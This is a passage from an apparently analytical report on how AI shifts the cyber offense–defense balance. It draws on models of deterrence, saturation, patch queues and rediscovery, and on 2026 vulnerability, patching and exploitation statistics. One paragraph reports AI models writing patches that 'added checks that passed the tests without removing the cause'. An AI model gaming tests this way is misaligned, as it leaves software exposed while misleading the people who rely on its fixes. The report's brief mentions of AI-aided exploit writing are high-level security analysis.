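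Under this condition, an AI tool that speeds up searching equally for both sides changes nothing, because m and r rise together. If the tool also speeds up repair, deterrence becomes easier. If it only makes attacks ten times cheaper, the firm has to raise the product of its two rates tenfold.

Deterrence is not always worth the price. If each day of access costs the firm $50,000, it can expect to lose about $14,600 per flaw without further spending. If the firm can buy only faster discovery, and each equal improvement in the rate costs the same, full deterrence is the best choice as long as it costs no more than $12,500 per flaw. Above that price, the firm does better to buy less protection and accept some break-ins. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender who can also invest in repair has the same 58% chance of a break-in as one who can't, but spends less than half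 as long under attack on average.

The condition assumes that the attacker earns money for as long as access lasts. That fits a spy who reads email for months but fits the payroll thief badly, because copying a database may take ten minutes, and after that a faster response makes no difference. Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to real attacks.

### What if both sides spend more?

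In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask the narrower question of what happens when both sides invest more.

Their model of software flaws is simple. A system has N flaws, the attacker has enough resources to find A of them, and the defender has enough to find D. Each side finds a random selection, independently of the other. When neither side can find more than N, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is:

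A × (N − D)/N

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find ten, the attacker has nine usable ones, because the two selections rarely overlap. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. After that the attacker's number falls, because the defender has missed so few flaws. It drops to nine when each side finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early phase, when the attacker's number rises, *gap exploitation*, and the later phase, when it falls, *defensive saturation*.

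The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. That assumption carries much of the weight, as one can see by letting the number of flaws grow in step with both sides' efforts:

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's usable flaws, if the system has 100 | Attacker's usable flaws, if the system always has twice as many as each side finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 45 |
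| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, the advantage never shifts to the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for this, writing that defence is favoured in the long run if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Lohn's expectation that AI will create more products to defend, and more complex ones, which would raise N, although AI may also help developers design products with fewer flaws.

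The second column also has a problem, because when each side finds 90 flaws out of 100, the attacker still has nine that the defender missed, and may need only one. Both sides have to find 99 before the expected number of such flaws drops below one. But two sides that use similar AI tools may find mostly the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender.

Saturation also has to be possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it is for missiles fired at a warship, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and the defender can't fill the sky with them. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors then doubles the number of missiles that get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that deceive people to later work, but the forged email seems closer to the missile than to the software flaw. Each email has some chance of fooling the clerk, and there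 is no limited stock of flaws for the firm to fix.

Two models from 2026 also account for the arrival of new flaws. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat unpatched flaws as a queue, which lengthens whenever flaws arrive faster than developers can patch them. They find that speeding up arrivals, attacks and patches by the same factor can raise the rate of successful attacks. This is partly because more flaws pass through the queue each year. If attackers exploit 5% of flaws before developers patch them, doubling the number of flaws doubles the number of successful attacks. Yun and colleagues find that the increase can be more than proportional. They also report that some flaws take far longer than average to patch, which keeps the backlog high for long periods.

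Delays also rise sharply as a team nears its capacity. In the standard queueing model that Cosandal and colleagues use, a team that can patch ten flaws a week and receives nine takes an average of one week to fix each, including waiting time. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 9.9 a week, the average rises to ten weeks.

Cosandal and colleagues then let the number of attackers grow exponentially while a flaw stays open, as news of it spreads. The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and its spare patching rate, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. Otherwise, long delays, though rare, allow so many attacks that the average is infinite. In one of their examples, AI improves attack and defence by the same factor, and patching keeps up but discovery falls behind.

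The infinity depends on attackers' interest growing forever. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which interest fades, which is probably closer to what happens with most flaws. But interest can grow very fast at first. They cite a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut software, in which an attacker with hundreds of AI agents ran code on a victim's system in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

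### The price of searching everywhere

So far, a unit of effort has meant much the same for attackers and defenders. *Tipping the Scales*, published in September 2025, argues that AI may change that. Older automated security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a firm could apply them to everything it owned. The most capable AI models do better the longer they run, but they cost money for every piece of code they examine, so a defender's costs grow with the attack surface.

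Suppose a thorough search costs $10,000 per program. A firm with 500 programs would have to spend $5 million to search them all, while a thief who picks one would spend $10,000. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the firm's budget fixes the number of tests per round, so ε falls as the surface grows. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, an essay from April 2026, holds that to harden a system, defenders have to spend more on finding exploits with AI than attackers will.

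*Tipping the Scales* says that AI tends to favour defenders at present, and that it gives more space to the possibility that AI favours attackers because of the consequences, not because the evidence for it is necessarily stronger. It also reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the firm's $5 million search would cost $50,000 two years later. The lower price helps the firm only in part, because by then the thief may be using a newer, more expensive model that finds what the old one missed.

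Spending more also doesn't always help. If a model can't identify how two harmless-looking mistakes combine into an attack, it won't find that attack even if it is run a thousand times. The side with the better model may then win even if it spends less.

The comparison of $5 million with $10,000 also assumes that every defender searches alone. Most of the firm's 500 programs are probably products that thousands of other firms use, so one search by a product's maker can protect all of those firms. Defenders can share what they find, while attackers usually have to keep their discoveries secret and repeat each other's work. But the payroll firm still has to search its own settings for mistakes like the password it left in a readable file.

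Running AI may be a small part of the defender's costs. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) divide those costs into finding possible flaws, checking them, proving that they matter, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. They argue that for defenders with large amounts of code, AI makes several steps cheaper, including finding possible flaws, drafting proof that they matter and preparing reports. The bottleneck then moves to checking the reports, reviewing patches and releasing them.

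Invented numbers can illustrate this using their formula for the cost of a confirmed flaw. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports at $5 each, 10% of them describe real flaws, and a person needs two hours at $100 an hour to check each report. The total is $205,000 for 100 real flaws, or $2,050 per flaw, of which the AI accounts for $50. Making the AI free would save about 2%. Making it accurate enough that half the reports were real would cut the cost to $410 per flaw. If AI systems can do the checking too, AI again accounts for more of the cost, and the original argument becomes stronger.

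Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla as a defender that can work at this scale. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox from all sources. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers and cannot hire help when the number of reports jumps. Attackers also have less need for careful checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, because there are no standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint attackers do not face.

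A defender can also get more protection from the same budget by using what it learns on one surface to protect the others. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender whose investment is spread over many surfaces, such as email, cloud accounts and staff computers. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking through an undefended surface, and spending the defender's whole budget on that surface would cut the chance to about 1.1%. If the defender instead divides the budget equally among 100 surfaces, Bono's formula gives a 9.3% chance on each. If the defender can fully use signs of an attack on any surface to detect attacks on all the others, the chance stays at about 1.1% however many surfaces the budget covers.

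Real firms learn less than that from their signals. An attack on the payroll firm's email may reveal little about its web server, and the clearest warning may be in another company's records. Bono argues that firms share too little of this information, because the benefit goes mostly to others, and spend too much on private defences that only divert the attacker to another firm. Bono makes this argument informally and has not derived it from a model with many defenders. The formal result also has a gap when the attack comes through a supplier. If an attacker compromises a product that thousands of firms install, shared signals can help those firms notice what the attacker does next, but they don't stop the compromised product from reaching them.

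## What do the records of software vulnerabilities show?

Cosandal and colleagues' model has separate rates for finding, repairing and attacking flaws, and public records now cover all three. In 2026, discovery grew faster than repair or attacks. Some large companies that searched their own code repaired far more flaws than before, while maintainers who received outside reports in bulk left most of the reported flaws unrepaired. Attackers also used more flaws than in 2025.

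### Discovery

The number of new vulnerability records (CVEs) passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Most of the growth came late in the year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,302 new records in January and 16,949 in October. It compared the CVE Program's list, which has 304,028 records since 2018, with records of when vendors fixed flaws and when attackers used them.

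The records can't confirm that AI, the obvious explanation, caused the increase. Only 268 records from 2025 credit an AI system. From January to October 2026, 2,290 did, but these made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's total. The true share must be higher, since most records name no tool and 57% of this year's name no finder. It is a little odd that the credited share stayed flat while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. Perhaps people who started using AI this year credit it as rarely as other users do.

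From January to October, the records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. One would expect this increase if AI lets people with little experience find flaws.

GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft issued two thirds of the extra records. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, whereas that number had grown at most 1.3-fold a year since 2019. Third parties, such as bug-bounty programmes, issued 1.6 times as many as a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery of flaws so far. This helps defenders because an owner can fix a flaw before disclosing it.

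The share of records rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, so the extra flaws are probably not trivial ones that nobody bothered to report before. A change in who reports could also produce such a rise, because an issuer with mostly severe flaws might have published more of them. But when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers at its 2025 level, the share still rose, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026.

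Severity ratings depend on who gives them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

Sources also disagree somewhat about whether AI finds worse flaws than people do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI had probably found let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. But Lbath and colleagues compared AI-credited records with other records from the same issuers and found that about the same share of each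 was rated critical or high severity.

Both results can be right if people mostly use AI to search important software, where flaws tend to be serious whoever finds them. Google's researchers give much the same explanation.

### Repair

Some companies have been fixing flaws in their own code much faster than before. In October 2026, Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year. Lbath and colleagues find that Mozilla and the Chrome team also shipped fixes at many times their earlier rates.

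Defenders do worse when one organisation finds a flaw and another has to fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also runs its own search of open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the *maintainers*, the people who look after each project, many of them volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own search. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

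| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's glossary defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude reported, before anyone checked it. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November, but the number without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

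VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, with only 15 new fixes since early September. It had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

The 217 are the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed". According to KIberblick, the 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched without answering Anthropic's report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 fixes on the September dashboard, so this broader count rose by about 200 between September and November. Dividing by all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. None of these figures include flaws that partners such as Microsoft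 find and fix in their own products.

VulnCheck's doubts about the accuracy of the findings are better supported. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid applies to the 6,376 candidates that outside security firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates as valid. The share of valid candidates could be much lower among the other 83%. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

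Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck, much as Pesoli and colleagues predicted. Under the new service, maintainers can ask for unchecked reports, which they get sooner but have to check themselves. Some maintainers were already struggling in May, when they asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

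Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws to outside maintainers:

| Programme | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep (AI, selected reports) | 87 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 (selected reports) | 376 | 93% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 (automated testing of Linux) | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
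| Patch the Planet (AI, in bulk) | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Project Zero and syzbot did not use AI in those years, and their results look much like those of AI programmes that report in the same way. So bugs reported in bulk were already hard to fix before AI, which has made the problem larger. The comparison is rough, because the programmes cover different software and some reports are much newer than others. Many of the reports that Anthropic sent directly may have been only a few weeks old.

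### Has repair become slower?

By the usual measures, the attack surface is not growing faster than defenders can map it. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to produce a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It took 16 to 26 days when the report credited AI.

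These medians include only flaws that somebody fixed. If a vendor fixes as many flaws as before, at the same speed, and ignores the rest, its median stays the same while its backlog grows. The Zero Day Initiative's median reached 148 days in the latest quarter, which may be a sign of trouble, but that figure is based on only six weeks and 28 cases.

Defenders may soon have less time to fix flaws before they are published. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time Anthropic waits before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Most fixes would arrive before publication if vendors matched Chrome's speed on AI reports, but months after it if they were as slow as the Zero Day Initiative's vendors.

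The organisations that process the records are short of capacity too. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product details to CVEs, stopped trying to analyse all of them in April 2026 and began choosing which to analyse. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A firm that relies on these details to identify which of its programs have a flaw may now have to work that out itself.

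In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two AI models six serious and complicated flaws to repair. The models rarely closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Often they closed only some of them, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

OpenAI has reported a much better result from its Defense Factory, an AI system that writes patches for partner companies. Developers later withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes. But developers usually withdraw a patch because it breaks something. A patch that closes only one of two ways into a program breaks nothing, so it may stay in place while the flaw remains open. Human patches also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

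A patch also protects nobody until they install it, and many firms test patches first because a patch can break other programs. Verizon, whose figures Lbath and colleagues cite, found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025.

### Exploitation

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws on record. By mid-2026, VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

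If attackers use a constant share of flaws, the number they use doubles when the total doubles. At 1.3%, they would use about 620 of 48,000 flaws and 1,300 of 100,000. At the higher total, a firm that has 1% of the affected software would face 13 emergencies a year instead of six.

Google's count of exploited flaws is lower, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has cautioned that it covers only the exploitation Google tracks. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate, from 10.6 to 17.6. Disclosures rose by about 90% over the same period, so the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell slightly, from roughly 0.26% to 0.23%.

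The share for 2026 will probably rise, because attackers often take months to start exploiting a flaw. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, the median time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of an attack was 80 days. Google's count ended in August, so attackers had had little time to use the flaws disclosed in July.

The increase was steeper for flaws that Google rates high-risk. Google counted attacks on 28 of these flaws in 2025 and on 75 in the first eight months of 2026, four times as many per month.

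Zero-days account for less than half of the overall increase, rising from about eight a month to 11 while the monthly total rose by seven. The rest of the increase came from *n-days*, flaws that already had a public patch when attackers used them. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after its patch, which shows them where the flaw was.

Finding a flaw in order to defend software can also help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven. Any customer who hadn't yet patched was worse off than before the discovery, unless attackers already knew about the flaw.

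Patrick Garrity, who compiled VulnCheck's figures, concludes that AI has so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. The figures support this only in part, because the 1,061 flaws are only those that people reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI keeps it secret, so it enters the records only if someone notices the attack. Even then, usually nobody can tell how the attacker found it. However, in May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

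### How soon do attacks follow?

The available measures of speed point in different directions:

| What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to listing by CISA as exploited (median) | 2 to 5 days each year, 2022–2025 | 2 to 5 days in 2026 |
| Publication to first evidence of attack, VulnCheck (median) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
| Patch to first attack, Mandiant (mean) | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 | −7 days in 2025 |
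| Publication to public exploit code (median) | 1 to 2 days, 2020–2025 | 5 days in 2026 |

Lbath and colleagues calculated the CISA figures using only flaws that the agency listed within 90 days of publication. If attackers exploited a flaw after 80 days instead of 120, it would enter this group and could even raise the median. VulnCheck includes the slower cases, so it can detect changes that the CISA figures miss. But it found that the number of flaws exploited within the first 31 days had stayed steady at roughly 200 per half-year. Attackers therefore seem to have sped up mainly on flaws that they used to leave for months.

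The negative figure from Mandiant, a security firm, means attacks began an average of a week before the patch. Most of the fall happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused it.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged CISA and repair times. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues don't capture. Claude Mythos Preview has written working browser exploits from public patches within hours, which shows that AI could speed up attacks.

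VulnCheck's steady early count is also less reassuring than it looks, because it ends in June and most of the year's growth in disclosures came later.

### An old stock or a new flow?

The surge may be temporary, as defenders use AI to clear out flaws that have been there for years. Or developers, now with AI writing much of their code, may be adding flaws faster than anyone can remove them. Mozilla's claim that "the defects are finite" depends on which explanation is right.

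At first, the number of discoveries can't show whether developers are adding flaws faster than searchers remove them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Each year developers add 50 and searchers find and remove 5%, also 50, so the total stays the same. Then AI triples the share that searchers find to 15%. Developers might keep adding 50 flaws a year, or AI-written code might raise that to 150. Searchers would find 150 flaws in the first year in both cases, but the total would fall to 900 in the first case and stay at 1,000 in the second.

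| Year | Old flaws found, in both versions | Newer flaws found, if developers add 50 a year | Newer flaws found, if developers add 150 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 108 | 14 | 42 |
| 10 | 35 | 38 | 115 |

In the first year, searchers find 150 flaws in each version. In the tenth, they find 73 if developers add 50 flaws a year and 150 if developers add 150. By then, the stock of flaws has halved in the first version and hasn't changed in the second. Old flaws become rarer in both, so the difference comes from the newer ones.

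Lbath and colleagues dated the flaws by finding the release that introduced each one. In July to October 2026, finders reported critical or high-severity flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Recent code, whether written by AI or by people, can't have introduced those flaws. Old flaws' share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, when it should have fallen if new flaws had caused most of the surge.

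The evidence favours a stock of old flaws as the source of much of the surge, but it does not show that the stock is shrinking. Most of the rise in records of old flaws matched the rise in records of all ages, so finders also reported many more young flaws. Either better searching or worse code would produce more reports of young flaws.

The dates are also incomplete. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of other flaws. People have pointed AI at old and important software first, which makes old flaws look more common. Much AI-written code runs inside a single company, where a flaw would never get a CVE. The records also don't show whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty code.

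AI-related software is a new source of flaws in Google's data. It accounted for over 1,500 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, and half of those were in tools for building and connecting AI agents. This is only about 2.5% of all disclosures in that period, but these tools are made to connect other systems, as the payroll firm's AI assistant connects its email to its database. A flaw in one tool could therefore become part of many combinations.

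If the stock of old flaws were running out, finders should eventually report fewer of them for the same effort. There is no sign of that yet, and the effort keeps growing. Lbath and colleagues project that the costs of a confirmed flaw and of an accepted patch will both soon be falling by a factor of 4.7 each year. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for nearly five times as many confirmed flaws after a year, even if developers had added no new ones. Earlier research on depletion is mixed. One study found no clear sign of it in mature software, while another found that the rate of discovery in the operating system OpenBSD fell after years of audits.

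A better test would run the same AI system, with the same budget, on each year's new code in a large program. Earlier searchers have already removed some flaws from the older code, so testers could use each release as it stood on the day it came out. If the system found more flaws in a recent year's new code than in an earlier year's, developers would be adding them faster.

### What a CVE count leaves out

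Even a perfect count of flaws would be a poor measure of combinations. Only one of the six useful components at the payroll firm, the website flaw, could have a CVE, and only if the site runs on a product that other people use. Two of the three working attacks on the firm therefore involve no CVE. Lbath and colleagues left network configuration and deception of staff out of their study because there is no comparable way to check such findings.

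The count also depends on who reports flaws. VulnCheck issues and analyses CVEs, and it is one of the six organisations behind most of this year's increase. Google notes that companies that run their software as an online service often fix flaws without requesting a CVE number. Two equally flawed products can therefore have very different records if only one company publishes every flaw it fixes.

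The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws, but an attacker can combine two flaws only where both are within reach, which is usually not the case for a flaw in a home router and a flaw in a hospital database. The payroll firm's risk therefore depends on how many of the 100,000 flaws are in its own systems and what they connect to there.

A new CVE does not necessarily enlarge the attack surface, since the flaw already existed and many CVEs are published together with a patch. A firm that installs patches quickly could end a year of 100,000 new CVEs open to fewer attacks than when the year began. But each CVE also gives attackers a hint about how to break into firms that never patch.

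Lists of exploited flaws have the same limitation. If an attacker combines two flaws to break into Firefox, the list gains two entries but doesn't show that they were used together. Logging in with a stolen password adds no entry at all. To see whether attackers are using more combinations, or longer ones, investigators would have to publish every step of each break-in, including the steps that needed no flaw.

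## Do independent searchers find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw stops only an attacker who knows about it or would have found it. Suppose an attacker will find 100 flaws in a program over the next year, and the program's maker finds and fixes 80. The attacker has 20 left if all 80 are among those 100, but still has 100 if none are.

*Rediscovery* occurs when two or more searchers independently find the same flaw. A high rate of rediscovery helps defenders who repair flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the program may contain so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, or the searchers may be using different methods.

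### Estimating how many flaws remain

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can tag and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has tags. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works for flaws. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as a catch.

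Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 80 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there must be 400 in total. In general:

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / shared finds

Together the teams found 160 different flaws, which leaves about 240 of the estimated 400 unfound. If the teams had shared 40 finds, the estimated total would be 200, and if they had shared only five, it would be 1,600. With the 20 finds they did share, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 260 to 510 for the total.

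The method also needs the program to stay the same. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version, credited to Dan Geer, in which a security team finds flaws but leaves them unfixed to see whether the testing team finds them again. It warns that the estimate may have little value if developers change the code quickly.

Similar tools are a bigger problem. Suppose a program has 400 flaws, but both teams use the same AI tool, which can detect only 160 of them. If one team finds 100 of those and the other finds 80, they will share about 50, and the formula will give a total of 160, which is only the number of flaws the tool can detect. Together the teams will have found about 130 flaws, so they will think they have found 81% of the total when they have found about 33%.

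Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on the website and the other on the database, their reports will overlap little even if the program has few flaws. False reports also inflate the estimate. If half of the second team's 80 reports are wrong, the estimate should be 100 × 40 / 20, or 200, instead of 400.

Some flaws may also be out of reach for everyone. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) compares a bug to a closed door, because the code behind it can't run until somebody fixes the bug. Until then, no number of teams can find flaws in that code by running the program.

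### Two estimates from 2017

A spy agency that finds a flaw can keep it secret and use it, or tell the software's maker. Secrecy is riskier if somebody else is likely to find the same flaw, so governments had reason to want to know how often flaws are rediscovered.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. They imagined an organisation that checks its stock of exploits once a year and discards those whose flaws have become public. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. With a check every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. If the organisation never discarded any, about 40% of the collection would have been public by the end of the period.

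Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at flaws that people had reported to software makers. They counted the share of flaws that at least two different parties had reported:

| Software | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
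| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) first put the rate at 15 to 20% a year in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, published in July. Days later they corrected it in *What You See Is What You Get*, because many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the US National Security Agency's secret flaws others would find.

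Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that one skilled private group already has, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw, whatever their skill. The private group kept flaws that worked in real operations, and these may be harder to find than the average reported flaw. Figures from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, which helps firms pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are consistent with this. People rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its data, compared with 28.1% of those in the next tier.

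Herr and colleagues could also count only duplicates reported before a patch came out, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Their records missed some duplicates that were reported in time. For example, two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one.

Some of the gap may come from how Ablon and Bogart counted. They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. Under their survival model, that means about 13.5% of exploits are lost each year, which is close to Herr and colleagues' overall rate. The lower figure of 5.76% is a median across years, and it is based on a stock that included exploits the survival estimate left out, such as those for old software that nobody maintains.

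### Duplicates every day

By early 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were receiving duplicate security reports every day. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who said this had "never happened before". Tarreau also said the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier.

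Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, confirmed this in April, writing in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Kroah-Hartman, 2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

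Duplicates can increase just because more reports come in, even if searchers haven't become more alike. Going from two or three reports a week to about seven a day is a twentyfold increase, which makes about 400 times as many pairs of reports that could match. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study that found a similar effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, when more people joined bug-bounty programmes and valid duplicates rose disproportionately.

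A rough calculation suggests that similarity matters too. Suppose seven reports arrive each day and each fix takes four days, so about 28 reported flaws are waiting at any time. If each new report were a random draw from N flaws, its chance of matching one of those 28 would be 28/N. One duplicate a day would mean N was only about 200. Linux surely has more flaws than that, since the automated tester syzbot alone reported 8,387 between 2019 and 2023. So the people using AI probably keep finding the same small group of flaws.

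Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the same discussion that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" were being reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026). The share of valid reports that overlap is higher. If people report 30 valid bugs, ten of them twice, 20 of the 40 reports concern a bug that somebody else also reported. Bagnall added that the invalid reports had so far each been invalid in a different way.

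The estimate of a third is directly comparable with Herr and colleagues' 12.7%, because both are shares of bugs. But it is one developer's impression of one project, and the true share could be quite different elsewhere.

### When models search the same code

Maintainers can't tell how many flaws the AI tools missed. Researchers can test this by having models search for flaws they already know about.

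*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, inexpensive models could find 95 CVEs that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system in eight open-source projects. Each model received the files that contained the flaw, but no description of it. Each model searched four times, both with and without a short briefing about the code. A separate AI model accepted a finding only if it matched the CVE's faulty code, cause, attack condition and effect.

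The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four searches. For every model, four searches found 12 to 20 more flaws than one. Mixing models helped slightly more than repeating one. One search by each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average. Twelve searches split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of Luna's four searches.

With the briefing, the ten models together found 84 flaws. A defender who used only Luna and fixed everything it found would leave 19 flaws that at least one of the other nine models found. An attacker using a different model, or several, could exploit those.

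Even so, the models' results were far from independent. All ten models found 21 flaws in common, and all ten missed another 11. If each model had found the same number of flaws independently of the others, we would expect all ten to find about 0.2 flaws in common and to miss about 0.03. Some flaws are easy for AI to find and others are hard. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C programs.

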